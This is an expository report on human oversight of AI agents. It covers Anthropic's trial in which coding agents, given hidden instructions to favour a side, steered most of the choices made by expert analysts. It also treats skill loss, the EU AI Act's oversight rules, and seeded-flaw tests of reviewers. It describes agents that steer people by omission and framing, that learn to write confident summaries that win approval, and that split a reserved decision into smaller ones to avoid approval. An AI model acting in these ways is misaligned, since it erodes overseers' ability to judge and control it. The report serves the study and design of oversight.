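METR's estimate of the pace of progress allows a rough check on how much human time remains in the work, though it doesn't measure who makes the decisions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that models improve through better methods and more computing power. If the whole process goes twice as fast without extra growth in computing power, the methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have become about four to nine times as productive, which is the square of two to three. Good ideas also get harder to find, so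 Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times.

By Amdahl's law, a researcher can work ten times as fast only if each piece of work takes no more than a tenth of the human time it used to. This is consistent with Anthropic's suggestion that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is limited evidence, because Cotra, who works at METR, had to assume how much labour matters, and staff tend to overestimate their gains. Cotra did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

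### Whether setting directions will remain a human job

*When AI builds itself* reports a test of how well models choose the next step in research. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed a Claude model the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best in April 2026 won 64%.

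The researchers had made a poor choice in every one of these cases, as Anthropic acknowledges. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been good, the models won only about 20% of the time. To do better than people overall, a model with these two success rates would need a share x of detours such that

0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) > 0.5

which requires x to be more than about 68%. Unless researchers go wrong at over two-thirds of such moments, they still choose better than the model on average. The test also compares a path that the judge knows to be bad with one that nobody has tried. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that they have caught up.

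Pistillo and colleagues cite signs that agents' research judgement is improving, including TasteVal, an October 2026 test that compares AI systems' taste in experiments with that of human experts. According to Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic considers two possibilities. Good judgement about which problems matter might require something that more data and computing power cannot provide, in which case people would keep setting directions. Or models might eventually acquire it, as they did the ability to explain jokes. Anthropic finds the second possibility plausible partly because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. Brilliant new ideas are rare, so a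 company might not need many to keep making progress.

Human control could weaken even if people kept the job of setting research directions. Suppose this job used to take 5% of a researcher's time and now takes all of it. She can direct 20 times as much research while giving each choice as much attention as before. If her agents produce more than that, she must either spend less time on each choice or let the agents make some of them, and either way more of the real authority would pass to the agents.

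OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pistillo and colleagues cite this target when they write that companies expect to remove people from the process entirely between 2027 and 2028. But OpenAI describes a system that would work under human supervision, and its report does not present removing people as a required goal. A capable automated researcher would make complete delegation possible, but companies could still choose to keep people involved.

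The evidence favours the second reading for choosing experiments, where models have improved quickly and later results often show whether a choice was good. It is much weaker for deciding what AI is for or how much risk to accept. People may disagree about those questions even when they agree on the technical facts, and a company can reserve such decisions for people however capable its agents become. People would then keep formal authority, but their real authority would depend on whether they could judge a proposal when agents had designed the experiments, run the safety tests and summarised the results. OpenAI has warned that people could end up unable to oversee research they no longer understand.

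In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in the one Pachocki favoured, which tracks how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. That measure leaves out the later stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a company could make its agents much better at research without approaching the limit.

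## Effects on the judgement and skill of the people who remain, 2025 to 2026

People who hand most of a job to an agent usually keep a few decisions they consider important. Working with the agent can affect the judgement they bring to those decisions. The agent may shape their view of a question before they have thought about it themselves. They may also lose, or never acquire, the skill they would need to disagree with it.

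### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People usually assume that experts who give their work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026.

The participants were 50 professional analysts who worked with causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, all of them could program in Python or R and had passed a test on the subject, 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. But Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that just under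 a third had worked in analysis for two years or less.

Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advisory service for a fictional farming co-operative. About 40% of the members had signed up for the service. The board wanted to know whether to expand or stop it, and had decided that it had to raise productivity by roughly 3% to 4% to be worthwhile. But the board had not defined productivity, so the analysts had to choose a definition and settle four other questions. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists all five questions with their options.

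| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their levels directly, adjusting for other differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |
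| Recommendation | Expand the service | Stop it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. Each of the first four choices could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, which is a lot when the threshold is 3% to 4%.

The researchers used a coin flip for each analyst and each row to choose which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions required the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying any data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned position.

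On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's assigned option 86% of the time. If the agents had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, whatever the analysts preferred, because coin flips decided which option each agent was assigned. For example, if all the analysts would have chosen yield per hectare on their own, about half of their choices would still have matched by chance.

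The 86% therefore includes some agreement that the agent did not cause. The researchers estimated that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If the agent's position settled 72% of the choices and the analysts' own preferences settled the other 28%, half of that 28% would still match by luck:

72% + 14% = 86%

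So the agent probably changed or settled nearly three-quarters of these decisions, which is still a very large effect.

Herdagdelen and colleagues found that analysts switched in 60% of cases where the agent disagreed with a position they had already taken, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. In 77% of decisions, however, the agent stated its view first, so the analysts had no earlier position to change. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

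The trial had only one task, used invented data and told the agent to take a side. An ordinary agent might present the options more evenly, so the figure could be lower than 86% in everyday use. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, but the main effect is too large for this to matter much.

### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when justifying their decisions, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Cornelißen reports that the analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

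The evidence does not establish that this was classic subconscious manipulation, as the economist Alex Imas describes it in a quote in 新智元. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and someone who finds an argument convincing may repeat it without thinking to say where she heard it. Some analysts may also have had no strong view and gone along with a reasonable suggestion. Herdagdelen and colleagues could not tell whether the analysts had been persuaded or had just gone along, but in both cases a manager reading their explanations would have had little idea how much the agent had contributed.

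Neither option was wrong, so this is not over-reliance in the usual sense, and a reviewer looking for mistakes would have found none in these choices. The agent also helped with the parts of the job that had right answers. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The size of that benefit is uncertain because only 11 people worked without AI, and they seem to have chosen to do so. The result still suggests why an analyst might reasonably trust the agent, even on questions where its skill at statistics does not make its preference better than hers.

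### Small choices and the final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on whether analysts recommended expanding the service. They were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend expansion when the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). This result does not establish that the analysts kept control of the decision that mattered most.

But the earlier choices largely determined the estimate behind the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agents' assigned positions on the first four decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

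An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that each of the four choices moves the estimate one point up or down from 3.5%, and that the board will expand the service if the estimate is higher than 3.5%. If analysts choose at random, at least three of the four choices will push the estimate up in 5 of the 16 possible combinations, or 31%. Now suppose the agent favours the higher option every time and analysts follow it 86% of the time. The chance of at least three upward choices is then

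0.86⁴ + 4 × 0.86³ × 0.14 ≈ 0.90

The chance of a result that supports expansion has risen from 31% to 90%, although the agent has never argued for expansion.

In the trial, coin flips assigned the agent's positions, so it pushed different analysts in different directions and the effects cancelled out. A normal agent would tend to push analysts in the same direction. When the researchers ran an agent with no assigned position, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, whereas five coin flips would produce any particular combination about 3% of the time.

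If many teams use the same model, their agreement may be weak evidence of what experts think. For example, a profession might be split evenly between two methods. If an agent that everyone uses settles 72% of choices in favour of one method, and the remaining choices still split evenly, 86% of analysts will end up using that method. An outsider could easily mistake this for a consensus. IT之家 reports that researchers warned of such false consensus, including among people who review the safety of AI systems.

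### Steering without a false statement

The simplest way an agent exerts this kind of influence is by leaving something out. It can recommend measuring yield per hectare and truthfully list the advantages, but an analyst who never thinks of operating costs can't choose to measure them. The agent in the trial rarely explained why a competent person might prefer the other option.

The order in which suggestions arrive also affects people's judgement. Cornelißen compares the agent's first suggestion to an anchor, psychologists' term for an initial number or idea that pulls later judgements towards it. In a meeting, people often adjust the first proposal and argue about its details instead of looking for a different one. A coding agent can strengthen this effect by starting work on its preferred option, because choosing another then means discarding that work.

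A summary can steer a decision even when the reader knows all the options. Suppose an analysis estimates a benefit of 5%, with a plausible range from 1% to 9%. An agent could report that the estimate exceeds the board's threshold, or that the benefit may be well below it. Both statements are accurate, but a board member who reads only the first will probably reach a different conclusion from one who reads only the second.

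An AI can change what a person thinks about even if she rejects all its suggestions. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) gives the example of a scientist who asks an AI to comment on a grant proposal. When it points out a problem, she may reject its solution but spend the afternoon on that problem and never consider a more serious one. Noticing that the AI has shifted her attention is a different skill from spotting a bad suggestion, which requires knowledge of the subject.

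### Whether expertise protected anyone

Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably predict which analysts would resist the agent. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate protective effect from expertise. It still shows that an agent can strongly influence a group of qualified people.

The analysts were also new to farming. They knew statistics, but they could not have learned from their training whether the co-operative's board cared more about land or money. Someone who had worked there for years might have known, and might have been much harder to steer on that point. An analyst could also have said that the answer depended on what the board wanted.

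Older research gives some reason to doubt that familiarity with a field is enough. Requarth describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and undergraduates different asking prices for a property. The prices affected the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly said they had relied on the property's features. In another experiment, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the result influenced their choice.

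Knowing about AI and its risks may do little to protect people's judgement. In a 2026 study that Requarth describes, people wrote essays on contentious issues with an AI that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the view the suggestions favoured, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented this. In a separate study, people used ChatGPT to help answer law-school admission questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their answers but judged their own performance less accurately.

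However, AI advice does not always change decisions in this way. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the groups. People may have firmer views about giving away money than the analysts had about weighting farms. The comparison could also have missed an effect if different advisers pushed people in opposite directions.

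*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) studied 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved them away from their initial leanings, even though the AI flattered them and offered more points in favour of what they already thought. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had predicted the opposite. The study attributes the movement mainly to useful information in the advice, so the AI's influence can improve a decision. But the model could also be pulling people who start on opposite sides towards its own position, and average movement alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

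### Programmers who learned with AI

An analyst who already knows causal inference can in principle identify the alternatives that an agent leaves out, but someone who learns the subject with an agent may never learn to do this.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this on 52 mostly junior software developers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The researchers had them write two small features using Trio and randomly assigned each developer to work with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

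The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, not 17% as *Schwächt KI die Coding-Skills?* (Dobler, 2026) reports. The largest gap was on debugging, which is finding out why a program does not work. Developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

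The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which probably taught them something about debugging. Among the developers with AI, those who handed over all the coding did badly on the quiz, while those who asked mainly about concepts and wrote the code themselves did well. These subgroups were tiny, and more curious developers may have chosen to ask more questions, so this is only weak evidence that the way people used the assistant affected their scores.

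The experiment shows that AI can reduce how much people learn from a task of about an hour. It does not show that the gap lasts, because the quiz came right after the task, or that experienced programmers forget what they know. It tested only a chatbot that answered requests. An agent that does the entire job might leave a learner with even less to practise.

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes a similar result from a field experiment with school students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better while they had it, but worse than a control group once it was taken away. A version that used the same model as a tutor, with guidance from teachers, avoided most of this loss. So learning depends partly on which work the AI leaves to the student.

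### Doctors after the introduction of AI

Better evidence about established skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and one measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

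*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, when doctors used AI for only some examinations. The 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

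They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true drop could be fairly small or much larger.

The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but a heavier workload or some other difference between the periods could also have lowered the detection rate. A control group of centres that did not introduce AI would have helped to rule this out.

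Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People who had done thousands of examinations seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the system to mark adenomas and searched less carefully when it was off. If so, they might become attentive again quickly once they know they have to work alone, without the months of practice that recovering a lost skill could take.

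Patients may still benefit overall. In a trial of AI in breast screening that Heydari cites, scan-reading workload fell by 44.3% with a similar cancer detection rate, and a later follow-up found that the AI-supported programme detected more of the cancers present. The trial did not measure how well radiologists would perform without AI after years of using it. A hospital would need to know how they perform both with and without AI to judge how much it would lose if the system failed.

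### How lost practice encourages more delegation

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose the skills they do not use. Heydari explains how this loss can lead to further delegation. Someone who delegates a task practises it less, so she becomes slower or less accurate at it. The agent then looks more attractive the next time, even if it has not improved.

Suppose a programmer has to update a database every month. When she is in practice, the job takes her 60 minutes by hand, or 50 minutes if she gives it to an agent and checks the result. Delegating saves her ten minutes, so she does it. Six months later she is out of practice and would need 90 minutes by hand, so delegating appears to save 40. By the end of the year she would need 120 minutes by hand.

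In the twelfth month the agent fails and she has to do the update herself. She has saved 110 minutes over the previous 11 months and now spends 60 more than she would have if she had stayed in practice. She is still 50 minutes ahead, so letting the skill fade was sensible. But if customers can't use the service until she finishes, each minute of delay might harm the company as much as losing three minutes of her time. The extra hour would then be equivalent to a loss of 240 minutes (60 of her time and 180 from the delay), more than twice what she saved.

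Nothing in the monthly comparison would have warned her. Ignoring the cost of switching between arrangements, Heydari's rule for choosing delegation over doing the work oneself is

Δ + γL > 0

where Δ is the immediate gain, L is the expected difference in later value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later results less weight. L is negative when delegation destroys a skill that will be needed. The programmer could easily see that Δ was ten minutes, but she had no record of L until the agent failed. A company might also never see L if its programmers change jobs before a failure occurs.

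A person who is still fully able to check an agent's work can also check it less because the agent makes fewer mistakes, as in the authority model. Heydari distinguishes this from lost skill, although checking less can lead to lost skill. For example, a reviewer who approves good work for a year without examining it may forget how to do so.

The usual measures can hide such a decline. In an example from Heydari, people at first score 90 with AI and 80 without it, and later score 85 with AI and 70 without it. The apparent benefit of the AI has grown from 10 points to 15, although scores have fallen both with and without it. Taking the AI away for a day would reveal the 70, but not what those people would have scored if they had worked without it in the meantime. Finding that out would require a comparison group that had worked without AI, which the colonoscopy study lacked.

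Delegating to AI may plausibly weaken people's skills, and weaker skills may lead them to delegate more, but the evidence that these effects form a lasting cycle comes mostly from mathematical models. The experiments with developers and students tested whether AI affected learning, and did not follow people to see whether weaker skills made them delegate more.

### Skills that may safely lapse

People have given up many skills to machines without much harm. Few programmers can write the machine code that a processor runs, because compilers translate their programs into it. A compiler almost always does the same thing with the same input, so programmers can usually ignore how it works. But an agent can misunderstand a request or choose an approach that its user would reject, so the user has more need to understand the result.

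Some knowledge of coding may nevertheless matter less than it used to, since knowing the subject of a task helps people more with coding agents than knowing how to program. Anthropic's *Economic Research* also reports that subject experts recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings. An accountant may have no reason to learn Python if she can tell whether a script's totals are right. But a script that does what she asked can still be unsafe. She could confirm every total and miss that the script sends her clients' records to a public website.

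Delegation may also teach people new skills. People who direct agents practise writing clear specifications, dividing up projects and comparing solutions, and they might use the time they save to learn more about their customers. Heydari argues that people can lose practice in doing the work while becoming better supervisors, but there is little direct evidence for this. His simulation assumes that people improve by reviewing an AI's work, which would not hold if they approved the work without looking closely.

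Whether people learn the work before they delegate it could matter a great deal. A senior engineer who starts delegating already knows what a bad design looks like, but a junior who delegates from her first day may never see enough bad designs to recognise one. The people Shen and Tamkin studied were closer to the junior's position. A company could therefore get excellent results from agents for several years while failing to train the people who will later have to supervise them.

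Heydari suggests preserving a skill when it is hard to relearn or replace, or especially valuable when the AI fails. How often people use a skill is a poor guide to whether it should be preserved. The programmer in the example needed to update the database by hand only once a year, but that was when a mistake or delay could do the most damage.

### The skills that oversight requires

A person can oversee much of an agent's work without being able to produce it at professional speed. She needs to read it, know what normal results look like, and find the cause when something is wrong. In programming, these skills are close to the debugging skills that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Remembering the exact name of a command matters much less, since she can look it up.

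The tasks a person practises also affect whether she is right where the AI is wrong. In an example from Heydari, two people with different learning histories both get 68% of answers right without help, but one can catch more of the AI's failures. A programmer who practises only the routine tasks that agents already do well may keep her overall score but lose the knowledge she needs to catch the agents' mistakes.

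The analysts in Anthropic's trial had to recognise that the agent had made a choice, think of the main alternative, and work out whether it would change the recommendation. Being able to catch errors was not enough, because the choices they handed over contained none. Someone who has done several analyses from start to finish is more likely to know where such choices arise, but she still has to look for them, and the analysts often did not.

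*Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a 2024 talk by a member of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, pointed out that a person might understand each agent and still not understand what a large group of them was doing together. The speaker proposed measuring how many agents people can follow at different speeds, how much their skills decay, and how easily they can take back control. Taking back control also requires enough skill to continue the work, or at least to leave it in a safe state, before the damage becomes permanent. For example, a manager who stops 20 agents at once without knowing which of them was halfway through changing a live database may leave the database only partly updated.

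## Rules and tests for keeping human approval meaningful, 2022 to 2026

European law will soon require companies to keep people able to take back control of some AI systems. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when something is wrong
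- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or overrule or reverse it
- stop the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar

Under a stricter rule for some biometric systems, nobody may act on a system's identification of a person until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

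Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems in amendments published on 24 July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
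| Certain regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the official text on EUR-Lex, systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The listed uses that Future of Privacy Forum names do not include ordinary programming, so Article 14 will probably not cover most work with coding agents.

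### Green's objection

Green (2021) argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, published in a law journal in 2022, that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how governments should use algorithms. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some required that a person be free to overrule the algorithm, and the strictest required "meaningful" oversight. He concluded that people could not reliably perform the oversight that any of them required.

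US judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. Police in London trusted a facial recognition system too much, believing its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. Green also cited research in which people kept over-relying on automation even after being trained and told to check it. This is a problem for Article 14, because overseers who remain aware of this tendency can still rely too much on the system.

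Green also argued that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that can only support sentences judges would have chosen anyway. To improve sentencing, the score has to change some sentences, and then its accuracy matters. Green argued that by relying on the judge's discretion, the court avoided deciding whether the score was good enough to use.

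When such a system causes harm, people tend to blame the official who approved the decision, even though that official usually had no say in designing or buying the system.

Green's evidence mostly concerns single predictions about people, and some of it is positive. One study he cited found that child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence better supports the claim that people often fail at oversight than the claim that they cannot do it. Green did not want governments to drop human involvement. He wanted an agency to publish evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before it could use an algorithm.

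### Designing oversight and testing it

Sterz and colleagues examined what makes human oversight effective in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). According to the summary in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), they hold that an overseer is effective only if she can change what happens (causal power), knows what is going on (epistemic access), is in a state to act on her judgement (self-control) and wants to prevent harm (fitting intentions).

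A person can have most of these and still be useless. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how it applied the algorithm. (The EDPS is the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data.)

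Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging human oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. A person can reduce harm by taking over when the system fails, by catching its errors or, most ambitiously, by working with it to get better results than either would alone. They also distinguish checking individual outputs from tracking a system's overall performance and retraining it when performance drops. They accept that human oversight is sometimes impossible, and that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent.

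*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways a regulator could check whether human oversight works. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has taken a course. This is cheap, but it does not show that the overseer would press the button in time. An experiment can show whether overseers catch errors, but it takes money and expertise, and the result may not apply to another workplace or the next version of the system. The paper suggests starting with a checklist and running an experiment where the checklist gives unclear answers.

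Green and his critics both want evidence that oversight works, but they differ mainly on where to place the burden of proof. Green would keep a system out of use until the evidence exists, while Article 14 sets out what overseers must be able to do but no minimum share of errors they must catch.

### How overseeing agents can wear people down

Even well-designed oversight may not last. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent all day has to pursue her own goal, follow a fast stream of the agent's plans and actions, and judge whether each is safe. She tires and starts to rely on shortcuts. Over months, she also gets less practice in the work she has to judge.

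They also describe a feedback loop that could arise if a developer trains an agent on its users' approvals. A tired user approves a short, confident summary more readily than one full of doubts, so the training teaches the agent to write short, confident summaries. The next user then has less reason to look closely, and the agent gets better at winning approval without getting better at the work.

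Support for this argument is uneven. Evidence on permission prompts and skill loss makes approval fatigue and lost practice plausible, but much of the cited research concerns people who used AI to write or learn, not people who were checking it. Reviewers who read an agent's work closely might keep their skills sharp. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research showing that people prefer and trust AI models that flatter them, which is one part of the feedback loop. They present the whole loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

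Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while it works, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones, so people are adapting somewhat, but interrupting more often doesn't necessarily mean catching more mistakes.

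Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups. The table gives an example from each, along with its most obvious cost.

| Group | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records her own view before seeing the agent's | Time on every such decision |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | Mistakes come to light later |
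| Behavioural monitoring | The company checks whether reviews get faster while approval rates stay the same | Surveillance of staff |
| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Lost output |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and work in shifts | More reviewers |
| Role design | The reviewer gains nothing from approving | A second person has to understand the work |

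Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring can also backfire. If a company rewards long review times, reviewers can leave the window open while they do something else. They cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Most of the remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper reports no trial of them with AI agents.

### Decisions that no agent may make

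The simplest way to keep a decision in human hands is to forbid agents to make it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies list the decisions agents may not make. Their examples include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the monitoring of agents, and retiring a model. Senior staff and safety committees make the most important of these decisions today, but no leading company has made clear which ones it will reserve for humans.

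A list of reserved decisions also needs limits that an agent cannot avoid by splitting a large decision into smaller ones. Suppose a company requires human approval for any training run that costs over $1 million. An agent could start 20 runs at $100,000 each and spend $2 million without asking. A limit on the total computing power that agents may use without approval would prevent this. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose how much computing power agents can allocate without approval, and to report any case in which an agent made a reserved decision.

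Reserving a decision for a person protects her formal authority, but whether she also has real authority depends on how she reaches the decision. The analysts who chose their agent's assigned option 86% of the time had the formal authority to choose the other one.

### Reviewing plans and irreversible steps

People can review each action more carefully if they review fewer of them. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, five of them irreversible, and the user has an hour for reviewing. If she approves every action, she has 18 seconds for each. She could instead spend 20 minutes on the plan and review only the five irreversible actions, with eight minutes for each.

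Tomašev and colleagues likewise recommend stricter controls on steps that cannot be reversed. An agent can draft an email or flag a database entry freely because someone can correct it later, but sending the email or deleting the database cannot be undone. Most sent emails do no harm, so it is sensible to stop the agent before steps that are both irreversible and potentially serious.

This works only if the software recognises those steps. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, but the agent may not have that information. A company can reduce both the risk and the number of interruptions by making more actions reversible, for example by holding deleted data for a week.

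The evidence for reviewing plans is encouraging but indirect. Claude Code users send back plans far more often than they refuse single actions, but this does not show that they notice serious flaws. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it, so something still has to check the agent's actions against the plan.

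### Forming a view first, and practising alone

If a person writes down her own answer before she sees the agent's, the agent's answer cannot influence what she wrote. The company also gets a record of how often she changed her mind after seeing the agent's answer.

Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts gives a rough idea of how much this might help. The agent shifted their analytical choices by 72 percentage points overall, and by a still large 53 points where they had already taken a position. The difference is consistent with a modest protective effect, but the analysts who took a position first were not randomly assigned to do so and may have had firmer opinions. They also did not have to write down their reasons, and doing so might have made them harder to sway.

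People also can't form a view on a question they don't know exists. An agent could list the open questions before recommending any answers, but it might leave out an important one. Someone who knows the subject is more likely to notice the omission, which is one reason to keep practising without AI.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, includes periodic tests of how operators decide without the system's help. These tests give operators practice and show whether they could still manage alone. The main support for these tests is the evidence that people lose skills they do not use. Neither the EDPS nor Mitchell and colleagues give a figure for how much practice is enough.

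The output lost by working without AI is easier to estimate. If a programmer works without AI one day in 20, and AI doubles her output, she loses half of what she would have produced that day, or 2.5% of her total. If AI multiplies her output by eight, she loses about 4.4%, and the loss cannot exceed 5%.

### Planting flaws to see who notices

The US Transportation Security Administration measures airport screeners' attention directly by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray pictures they are watching and counting how often the screeners spot the weapons. US clinical laboratories must likewise process test samples mixed in with patients' samples, or face sanctions. The regulator does not tell them the known results of the test samples.

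Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to run seeded-flaw tests, in which testers plant known errors in real work, such as a code change that hides a way for an intruder to get in, and measure the share that reviewers catch. Apollo Research, where they work, has already tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers by planting failures in records of real agent work. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published equivalent for the human reviewers who come after the companies' monitors.

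Suppose a company plants 300 flaws and its reviewers catch all of them. If they really miss a fraction q of flaws, and each flaw is an independent test, the chance of a perfect score is

(1 − q)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when q is about 1%. If the miss rate were higher, a perfect score would be even less likely, so the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. With 30 flaws, a perfect score would show only that the rate is below about 10%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 flaws.

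This assumes that reviewers act as they would if nobody were testing them. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how well they review. The flaws also have to resemble real ones. If all 300 came from the same template, reviewers could learn to recognise it and catch every one while still missing one real flaw in five. A reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score, so testers also need to count how much sound work each reviewer rejects.

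The test can improve reviewers' attention, because planted flaws give them something to find. The EDPS lists regular planted anomalies among its "vigilance aids", provided they do not harm operators' performance or affect members of the public. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed flaw could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The benefit may disappear when the planting stops, in which case the last test would overstate how well reviewers do afterwards.

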